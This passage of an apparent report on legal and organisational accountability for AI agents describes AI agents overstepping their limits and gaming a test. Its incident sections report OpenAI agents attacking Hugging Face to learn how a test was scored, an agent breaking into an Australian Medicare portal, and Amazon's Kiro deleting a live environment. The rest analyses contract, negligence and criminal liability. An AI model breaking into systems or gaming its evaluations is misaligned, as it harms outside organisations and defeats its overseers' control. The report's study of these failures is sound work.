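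OpenAI warned the victim nine days after the break-in began. The first sign of trouble had come about six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, with two weeks left, staff knew what was causing the alert and could have had the test stopped. They had time to act but misjudged how serious the problem was. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, which another team had observed in May. A single owner who received both reports might have connected them, which is a better reason to name an owner than the hope that one person will watch every run.

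OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that, by default, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In its technical report, OpenAI promises "clear visibility and ownership" of such problems, which suggests that ownership had been unclear. The new duties go to teams, and the plan doesn't commit OpenAI to naming a person responsible for each group of agents.

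#### How far outsiders could check the explanation

OpenAI explained the incident quickly, but its first explanation needed correcting. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood, working from about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs, concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many agents had already found a way to produce the right answers. They attacked another company because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got those answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. If OpenAI had fixed only the problem it described in July, for instance by hiding the answers better, it would not have addressed this motive.

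The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI decided which questions they could examine and was able to remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

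*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise or the company's response, because the agreement left these out. The independent evidence is therefore fairly good on what the agents did but includes almost nothing on which people at OpenAI should have acted, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for that. Anonymous sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, which fits the company's own dates.

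Each company repaired its own systems. Their public statements don't mention compensation, though OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI also withdrew the main model involved, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These were real setbacks, but OpenAI chose them itself. Outside pressure came in November, when California sued the company. OpenAI's account attributes the 27 June decision to "on-call response staff" and lists the post's author as "OpenAI".

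### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had caused trouble in Australia three weeks earlier, but nobody there knew until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament at a senator's request.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave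 similar reassurance in his first public account.

It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

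Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only when reviewing "billions" of past agent runs, so the delay reflects a lack of monitoring at the time. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already documented what the agent had done. The company may have wanted to confirm the details first, but it could have sent a short warning in the meantime.

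When OpenAI did write to the government, its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. A weekend passed before they began to test whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The government could have moved faster, but 83 of the 92 days had passed before the email arrived.

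OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. Hugging Face was already investigating and had made the attack public, so OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent. The Australian agency didn't know there was anything to ask about. Organisations in that position depend entirely on the deployer to tell them, and the agent's ownership records wouldn't help them if the deployer delayed.

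Officials were furious that the breach was disclosed late (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*).

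The Australian government also examined its own conduct. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers how agencies share information and escalate reports, what AI companies should have to disclose, and criminal offences. Information Age writes that the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

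Altman is the person at OpenAI who most visibly faced a complaint. He did so as head of the company, and there is no sign that he was involved with this particular agent. The released documents identify Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, who alerted colleagues on 14 September. OpenAI's email came from its "security team".

### Amazon's outage and the meaning of "user error"

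In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

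Amazon published a reply disputing this. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it.

These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Amazon explained why the agent could delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources described why it did. Wrong permissions can explain the agent's access without settling whether deletion was a sensible fix. One test is whether a competent engineer with the same access would have done the same thing, but neither account gives enough detail to tell. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation about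 settings, but that doesn't make the explanation false.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, among other safeguards. If one engineer's settings could lead to a 13-hour interruption, the company had allowed a single mistake to go unchecked. "User error" may therefore accurately describe the immediate cause and still point to a failure by Amazon. The SEC took much the same view of the missed server at Knight Capital.

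The outage is also a borderline case of unattended operation, because an engineer had given the agent its work, so Amazon had a user it could blame. With a background agent, the nearest equivalent to that user is whoever set its permissions, and a company looking for a human error would probably start with the named owner.

### Who did each part

The four parts of answering for an agent went to different parties, and some went to nobody:

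| Case | Explain | Stop | Repair or pay | Bear a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged email reset | The researchers, who had complete logs | Nobody; the owner learned of it afterwards | The owner reinstalled the email | Nobody |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI and METR | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI a week later on its own | Each company repaired its own systems | Nobody by late August; California has since sued OpenAI |
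| Medicare portal | OpenAI, after 83 days | Nobody while the agent was running | Services Australia worked on securing the portal | OpenAI faced public criticism and apologised |
| AWS | Amazon, in reply to a newspaper | Not described in the public accounts | Amazon restored the service | No public sanction |

The victims did much of the investigation and repair themselves. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its own systems, and Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check a flaw that OpenAI had known about for weeks. Even in the staged study, the person who lost the email repaired it. It may matter more to an outsider that the deployer comes forward and pays for this work than that it can name an owner.

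The staged study is the only case in which an identifiable person answered for a particular agent. He owned the agent and had complete control of it, and the loss was small and mostly his own, so he had nobody else to satisfy. In the other cases, outsiders wanted data protected, systems repaired and assurances about the future, which only the company could provide.

OpenAI or Amazon may have disciplined someone privately without publishing a name. There is good reason not to name on-call staff, since people who expect public blame may be slower to report what they saw, and OpenAI needed early reports in May and June. But without names, outsiders can't tell whether a company has protected a junior employee from unfair blame or a senior one from deserved criticism.

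### Which incidents become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm or how companies usually respond, because each became public in an unusual way. Hugging Face was able to detect the attack and chose to disclose it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching old records, and the details of the delay came out because a senator requested documents. The public learned of the AWS outage from people who spoke to a newspaper.

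METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Without a common log, a company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI appears twice here partly because it disclosed a lot, so its share of the cases is weak evidence that its agents are more dangerous than its competitors'.

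The selection also favours large technology companies and dramatic break-ins. Two of the cases involved research agents with reduced safeguards, quite unlike an agent that handles purchasing for an ordinary business. A mistake like the distributor's pump order would probably never be published, because the supplier made a sale, the bank processed a valid payment, and the installation firm knows only that its pumps will be three weeks late.

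## Who is legally liable for an action no person chose?

Nobody can sue the stock agent, because it is software with no money to pay a judgment and no standing to appear in court. Any claim over the 02:10 order would have to be against a person or a company, usually first the deployer, which put the agent to work. Whether the deployer is liable depends on the kind of case. The law is fairly clear about contracts that no person reviewed, less clear about harm caused by carelessness, and hard to apply to crimes that require intent.

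### Why the law treats an agent as a tool

In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, such as an employee who buys stock for a distributor. Legal agents owe duties to the party they act for and can be liable if they exceed their authority. An AI agent can do that employee's work but cannot owe a duty or pay damages.

Courts and legislatures generally treat an AI agent as equipment. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". This puts the risk on whoever deploys the agent, which makes sense because the deployer sets its limits, profits from its work and can buy insurance. If the agent itself were liable, a company could avoid paying for harm by giving its riskiest work to software with no assets.

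Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar answer from a theory of how independent parts of a system cooperate. Burgess argues that each part is responsible for what it accepts from the others, and that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. This is a technologist's argument about causes and has no legal authority, and the "owner" need not be a named employee. Burgess also expects the comparison between agents and tools to weaken as agents reason more independently.

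### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, the main law on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is any program that starts an action or responds to a message without human review, so the stock agent qualifies. The intention required by contract law comes from the decision to set up and use the program.

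Section 14 establishes that such a contract can exist, but the Act mostly leaves the question of when a party can escape one to the ordinary law of mistake. It gives a special right to an individual who makes a slip while dealing with a machine, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the machine gave no chance to correct it. A company whose own machine makes the error has no equivalent right. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* allows a court to grant relief for "electronic mistake", but it is part of a separate law for contracts about software and digital information, so it would not help a buyer of heating pumps.

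UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Four of its articles bear on the pump order:

- Article 5: a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- Article 6: an offer or acceptance is not invalid merely because it relied on data that changes continuously, such as a stock feed.
- Article 7: an automated action belongs to whomever the parties' agreed procedure identifies or, if they agreed none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not change this.
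- Article 8, which is optional: the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Lawyers call the rule in Article 7 "attribution." It identifies the person or company behind an action, and other law determines the consequences. To decide who used the system, a court could consider who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not need to have known about the particular action.

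### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the leading judgment on mistakes in trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and offers on the exchange dwindled. Quoine's system then calculated that two other customers might not be able to repay their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

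B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, for use when the market was empty. In 13 trades at that price, B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for roughly 3,092. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake. A party can generally escape a contract for mistake only if the other side knew about the mistake, or in some cases should have known. But no person on either side knew about these trades when they happened. Most of the judges looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that when he set the price, he neither knew nor should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and that he had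 not meant to exploit such a buyer. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

The majority also found no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed. The customers were mistaken only about the circumstances, since they had assumed the exchange would not fail.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown, so he evidently recognised the error at once. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because nobody else had yet relied on them.

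The majority's rule gives certainty to companies that agree to trade by machine, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the programmer's thinking was a reasonable guide to why it offered a price. Someone who writes a few lines of instructions for a language model may never have thought about prices. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case. Mance's test may be easier to use because it doesn't require finding a mind behind the output.

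English lawyers see the same difficulty. In *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, the law firm Browne Jacobson writes that liability for older ordering systems clearly rests with whoever programmed the limits, whereas agents may produce results "no human anticipated or authorised". The firm thinks such agents may eventually need their own rules.

### Is the distributor bound by the 02:10 order?

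The distributor and the supplier probably have a contract under section 14 or the Model Law, because the distributor used the stock agent to buy stock, and the agent ordered pumps and accepted the supplier's terms.

Mistake is a weak defence here. The distributor was mistaken about how many pumps it already had, which was its reason for buying, but not about the terms of the order. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed an English case from 2008 in which the energy company Statoil settled a claim after getting the date of a ship's unloading wrong. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding. By that reasoning, the distributor might be bound even if someone at the supplier had known the stock figure was wrong.

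Article 8 of the Model Law would favor the distributor more, but the distributor would still have to meet both conditions. The distributor had set no maximum quantity and relied on one outside feed, so the supplier could argue that an oversized order was foreseeable. The supplier also had little reason to suspect an error, since suppliers welcome large orders at a discount, and such an order is not an obvious mistake like a price 250 times the market rate.

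The distributor might do better to challenge only the term on returns. According to UNCITRAL, Article 8 can apply to a single term as well as to a whole contract. The distributor could argue that nobody expects a stock-ordering program to give up legal rights. The supplier would reply that it had offered a discount in exchange, which is ordinary bargaining.

A limit of 300 pumps would have helped in this dispute only if the supplier had known about it, because a seller can generally rely on an order that appears authorised, whatever the buyer's private instructions were. The distributor could tell its suppliers in advance that no order above 300 pumps is binding until a named person confirms it, and Article 7 would give effect to such an agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains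 draft standard terms for businesses that contract this way. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft.

The distributor could also try to recover its loss from the software firm that supplied the wrong figure. How much it could recover would depend on their contract, and software contracts often cap damages. The loss would be less than £90,000 because the distributor has the pumps. If it could resell the surplus for £70,000, it would claim about £20,000 plus storage costs.

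### When an agent harms a stranger

Contracts give little protection to people who never dealt with the deployer. Suppose the distributor also runs an agent that adjusts heating controllers in customers' homes overnight to save energy. One night it switches off the heating in an empty flat during a frost. A pipe bursts, and water ruins the flat below.

The neighbour downstairs has no contract with the distributor and would probably sue for negligence. To win, the neighbour must show that the distributor owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage of a foreseeable kind. The exact sequence of events need not have been foreseeable. A company that lets software turn off heating in winter can foresee frozen pipes, even if it can't foresee why the model would turn off the heating on a particular night.

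An AI agent's individual errors are hard to predict, so a deployer could argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular one. But agents are well known to make odd mistakes, so a careful deployer would limit the harm any mistake can do. The case for such limits is stronger when a company is less able to predict what its agent will do.

What counts as reasonable care depends on the risk and on the cost of reducing it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A party is careless if

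B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the heating agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a burst pipe on each of 100 cold nights, and the average damage is £50,000. The expected loss is about £5,000 a winter. If a rule that prevents the agent from turning off the heating in a frost costs £500, leaving it out looks careless. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. Voluntary guidance such as IMDA's could also become evidence of what a careful deployer does, although breaking it would not prove negligence.

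Negligence law offers less protection against financial losses. The small installation firm whose pumps came three weeks late suffered no injury or property damage, and English courts seldom compensate strangers for purely financial loss. Its realistic claim is against the supplier, if their contract promised a delivery date. The distributor did nothing unlawful to the firm by buying a large number of pumps, even by accident.

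### Employers are liable for staff but not for software

An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If an employee of the distributor had carelessly turned off the heating, the neighbour could have recovered damages from the distributor without showing that its management was at fault.

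This rule doesn't extend easily to an AI agent. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone the employer answers for, and software owes nobody a duty of care. The neighbour therefore has to show human carelessness. An employee may have set the agent up badly, which would make the distributor vicariously liable, or the company may have failed to test or monitor it properly.

If neither happened, the neighbour may recover nothing in negligence, even though they might have been compensated if a human employee had done the same thing. Replacing staff with agents could therefore move some losses from companies to strangers. Courts could extend vicarious liability by analogy, but a deployer shouldn't assume either outcome.

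### Defective software under EU law

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, removes the need for some victims to prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The older rules still cover earlier products.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which comes close to describing an action no person chose.

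Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, though importers and some others can also be liable. A deployer can count as the manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's, but not if it merely uses one. The distributor might therefore be liable if it had developed the heating agent itself.

The directive protects only natural persons, meaning human beings, and only against certain kinds of damage:

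| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The neighbour's furniture | Yes |
| Stock in a shop below the flat | No, if the owner used it only for business |
| Loss of a person's private data | Yes |
| £90,000 spent on unwanted pumps | No |

So the directive could help the neighbour but not the distributor, the installation firm or Hugging Face. It also would not apply to a purely British case, which comes under the UK's older product liability law.

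### "The AI did it by itself"

At least one company has tried to blame its software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

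AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The committee knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded, so the law is mostly preventive. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

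The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would keep relevant evidence about the AI out of court. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that late amendments clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, and the plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim.

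A deployer can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. These defences are hard to tell apart because both may be based on the same events. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really the forbidden defence that the agent acted alone. A sensible test would be whether the deployer offers evidence about its own precautions or only about the agent's independence.

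In a California court, AB 316 would therefore stop the distributor from blaming the agent for the burst pipe, but it wouldn't make the distributor liable. The argument would be about what the company and its staff had done.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In the biggest legal test so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety.

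The suit relies partly on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The suit also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), relaying the Guardian's report, says the state wants civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from practices he considers risky.

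Neither theory requires proof that anyone at OpenAI chose the attack. The state is challenging the company's earlier decisions about testing and safeguards, and Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's own timeline gives him some support, because it shows that staff misjudged warnings weeks before the attack.

Bonta also said the attack was one of 80 known "loss of control" incidents, but the Guardian's report doesn't identify the other 79. The figure is weak evidence until the state lists the incidents.

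Public nuisance may be harder to prove than deception. In the claim's most prominent success in California, an appeal court in 2017 held former makers of lead paint responsible for promoting it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply that it was testing models internally and promoted no use it knew to be dangerous. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, which documents can show.

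OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI did not publicly claim that its agents alone were to blame. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests the industry knew about the risk, which makes the harm more foreseeable.

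The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has tested these allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Even if the state wins, penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to be compensated.

### Crimes that require intent

If an employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors would have had an obvious suspect. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The main US computer crime statute punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

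A person who tells an agent to break into a system meets these conditions, just as if they had used any other program. But no person directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. An agent may have generated text describing a plan to break in, but criminal courts cannot convict software, and that text is not evidence of what an employee intended.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, fits somewhat better. Someone who knew that an agent tended to break into other companies' systems and ran it anyway might be reckless. Even so, many computer offences would not apply. Under section 3 of the UK act, for example, recklessness about damage to a computer is enough, but the person must still know that the act was unauthorised.

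Prosecuting the company raises the same problem. Courts usually attribute the state of mind of an employee or senior manager to the company, and here there may be no guilty state of mind to attribute. The UK's offences of failing to prevent bribery or fraud also require an underlying crime by a person connected with the company.

Legislatures can create offences that don't require intent, as they have for pollution and food safety. An offence of running a powerful agent without reasonable safeguards would punish a choice that people made. Australia's review of the Medicare breach covers criminal offences, so it may address this gap. Requiring intent for serious crimes still makes sense because it protects people from going to prison for accidents. Civil claims like California's are better suited to cases where a company was careless but nobody meant harm.

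### When the owner is personally liable

Naming an employee as an agent's owner doesn't transfer the company's liability to that person. A register of owners is an internal record that outsiders never agreed to, so the distributor can't answer the neighbour's claim by saying that its operations manager owns the agent.

The title also does not make the manager a party to the agent's contracts, because the manager was acting for the distributor, which bought the pumps. UNCITRAL notes that a person using an automated system may well be doing so for somebody else, and that its attribution rule does not displace the ordinary law of agency. A token that lists "operations-manager" can therefore help show who authorised the agent without making that person owe £90,000.

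An employee can still be liable for their own wrongs. The main situations are these:

- The employee carelessly causes injury or damage to property. Suppose the heating agent's owner switched off its frost protection to stop repeated alerts. The neighbour could sue both the owner and the distributor.
- The employee deliberately uses the agent to break the law, for instance by telling it to copy a competitor's files.
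- The employee lies about an incident to a customer, a court or a regulator.
- A statute gives the employee a personal duty, as senior manager rules do in UK finance.

An owner who failed to notice a fault is much safer. The neighbour would have to show that the owner personally owed them a duty, and an internal title doesn't establish one. For purely financial losses, English law generally holds an employee liable only if they personally accepted responsibility towards the claimant. Claimants also tend to sue the company because it has more money and is usually insured.

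The employer could in theory recover its losses from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the UK's highest court held a lorry driver liable to his employer for the cost of an accident he had carelessly caused. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. California goes further and generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Most owners are more likely to face discipline or dismissal than a bill for damages.

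Personal claims may be more likely against the people who run a company. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the state's Attorney General seeks to hold personally liable for his own "reckless and willful conduct." According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The case concerns ChatGPT, not background agents, and its allegations about Altman depend on what he did as head of the company. An operations manager with no say in the product's design would be a much less obvious defendant.

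### What an injured outsider has to prove

The neighbour in the flat below knows only that water came through the ceiling. Other people have most of the facts the neighbour needs to win a negligence claim.

| What the neighbour must show | Where the evidence is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent turned off the heating | The controller's log | The log contains only a shared key |
| The distributor ran the agent | Account and contract records | The records lead only to a cloud provider |
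| The distributor was careless | Test results, past alerts, the agent's limits | Nobody kept the tests, or nobody ran any |
| The carelessness caused the damage | The agent's inputs, instructions and model version | The provider has replaced the model |
| The size of the loss | Photographs and repair bills | Usually little |

The first two can prevent a claim from being brought at all. Hugging Face's skilled staff couldn't tell from their logs whose agents had attacked, and a householder would have much less expertise and evidence. English courts can order a company that has become mixed up in a wrong, such as a cloud provider, to identify the customer responsible, but the neighbour has to know which company to name and has to pay for the application.

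Carelessness is often the hardest to prove. The Hand formula requires the probability of harm, and the deployer is probably the only party that has tested the agent. If the deployer kept no results and the model has since changed, an expert can only estimate that probability. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't normally happen when people take care, but a deployer could reply that agents occasionally fail even when people are careful.

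Contract disputes have similar gaps. Patel argues in *Contracting by Agent* that the legal analysis is unstable from the start if nobody can show who acted or whether the agent had authority. UNCITRAL acknowledges that the parties may not have access to information about a system, particularly when an outside provider runs it and the law protects the information as secret.

Once a claim is under way, a court can usually order the other side to hand over relevant documents, if they still exist. In England, a claimant generally has six years to sue for damaged property, while the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that routinely deletes its logs may have none left by the time a court orders disclosure.

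The new EU product liability directive addresses some of the difficulty of proving a claim. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A neighbour suing the distributor for negligence in an EU country would therefore have to rely on national rules of evidence, and would benefit from promptly asking the company in writing to preserve the agent's logs.

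## Who answers when agents of several organisations act on one another?

The 02:10 order passed through the systems of a software firm, a distributor, a supplier and a bank, and nobody at any of them could see all of it. For example, the distributor's operations manager had no access to the supplier's sales agent, and the supplier could not check the stock figure behind the order.

### How agents of different companies connect

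An agent can use another company's systems by calling a tool, such as a stock feed, or by exchanging messages with that company's agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives tools a uniform interface. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" listing its abilities, so that other agents can find it, assign it a task and receive progress reports.

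In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compared these protocols with what they think safe delegation between agents requires. All three work at Google DeepMind, and two of the protocols in the table are Google's.

| Protocol | What it handles | What Tomašev and colleagues find missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tool calls and their results | Rules on permitted use, the reasoning behind a result, and liability |
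| A2A | Finding agents, assigning tasks and reporting progress | Proof that a "completed" task is complete, and a structured way to agree on scope, cost and liability |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed authority to spend money | Checks on the quality of the work, payment in stages, and a way to take money back |

A stock figure of 12 in the correct format would pass through MCP whether or not it was true.

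An owner can see even less when the other company delegates part of the work. Suppose the supplier's agent hires a haulier's agent to deliver the pumps. The distributor has no contract with the haulier, so it may have no right to monitor the delivery. The supplier may also prefer not to reveal which haulier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the supplier monitor the haulier and send the distributor a signed report. The distributor would then need assurance, perhaps from an independent certifier, that the supplier monitors well. This is practical, but the manager would depend on a summary from a company that wants to look reliable.

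*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, describes a logistics agent that may book freight up to a maximum fee. An agent three links further down the chain breaches that authority, where no merchant answers for the sale and there is no procedure for disputing it. In the Microsoft-funded paper *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) call for records that let investigators reconstruct both what each agent did and how authority and decisions spread between agents.

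Companies also have trouble identifying each other's agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told the US government that agents and tools often have no identifier that any company can look up, so companies maintain lists of approved agents by hand. NIST adds that a business may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer. NIST's first project on agent identity, which Booth and colleagues proposed, will not solve this because it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

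### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything. He also rejected blaming the group as a whole, since this lets each member off too easily.

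In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability:

- many hands: several people and companies build a system, so a failure rarely leads back to one of them
- bugs: developers treat errors as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault
- the computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine for what its makers or users did
- ownership without liability: companies claim property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it causes

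All four barriers apply to agents. "Models make mistakes" is a new version of the excuse about bugs, and Air Canada tried to use its chatbot as a scapegoat. The first barrier is higher when the people involved work for different companies. Inside one company, a director can demand everyone's records and order a change, but nobody has that authority over the software firm, the distributor, the supplier and the bank together.

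Thompson's method still gives some answers about the pump order. The software firm sent a wrong figure. The manager, if allowed to set a maximum quantity, failed to do so. Whoever configured the stock agent let it bargain over return rights. The supplier offered a discount in exchange for those rights, which is normal business. These are mostly small failings, and together they may not justify blame in proportion to a £90,000 purchase.

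### Five agents that each meet a 1% tolerance

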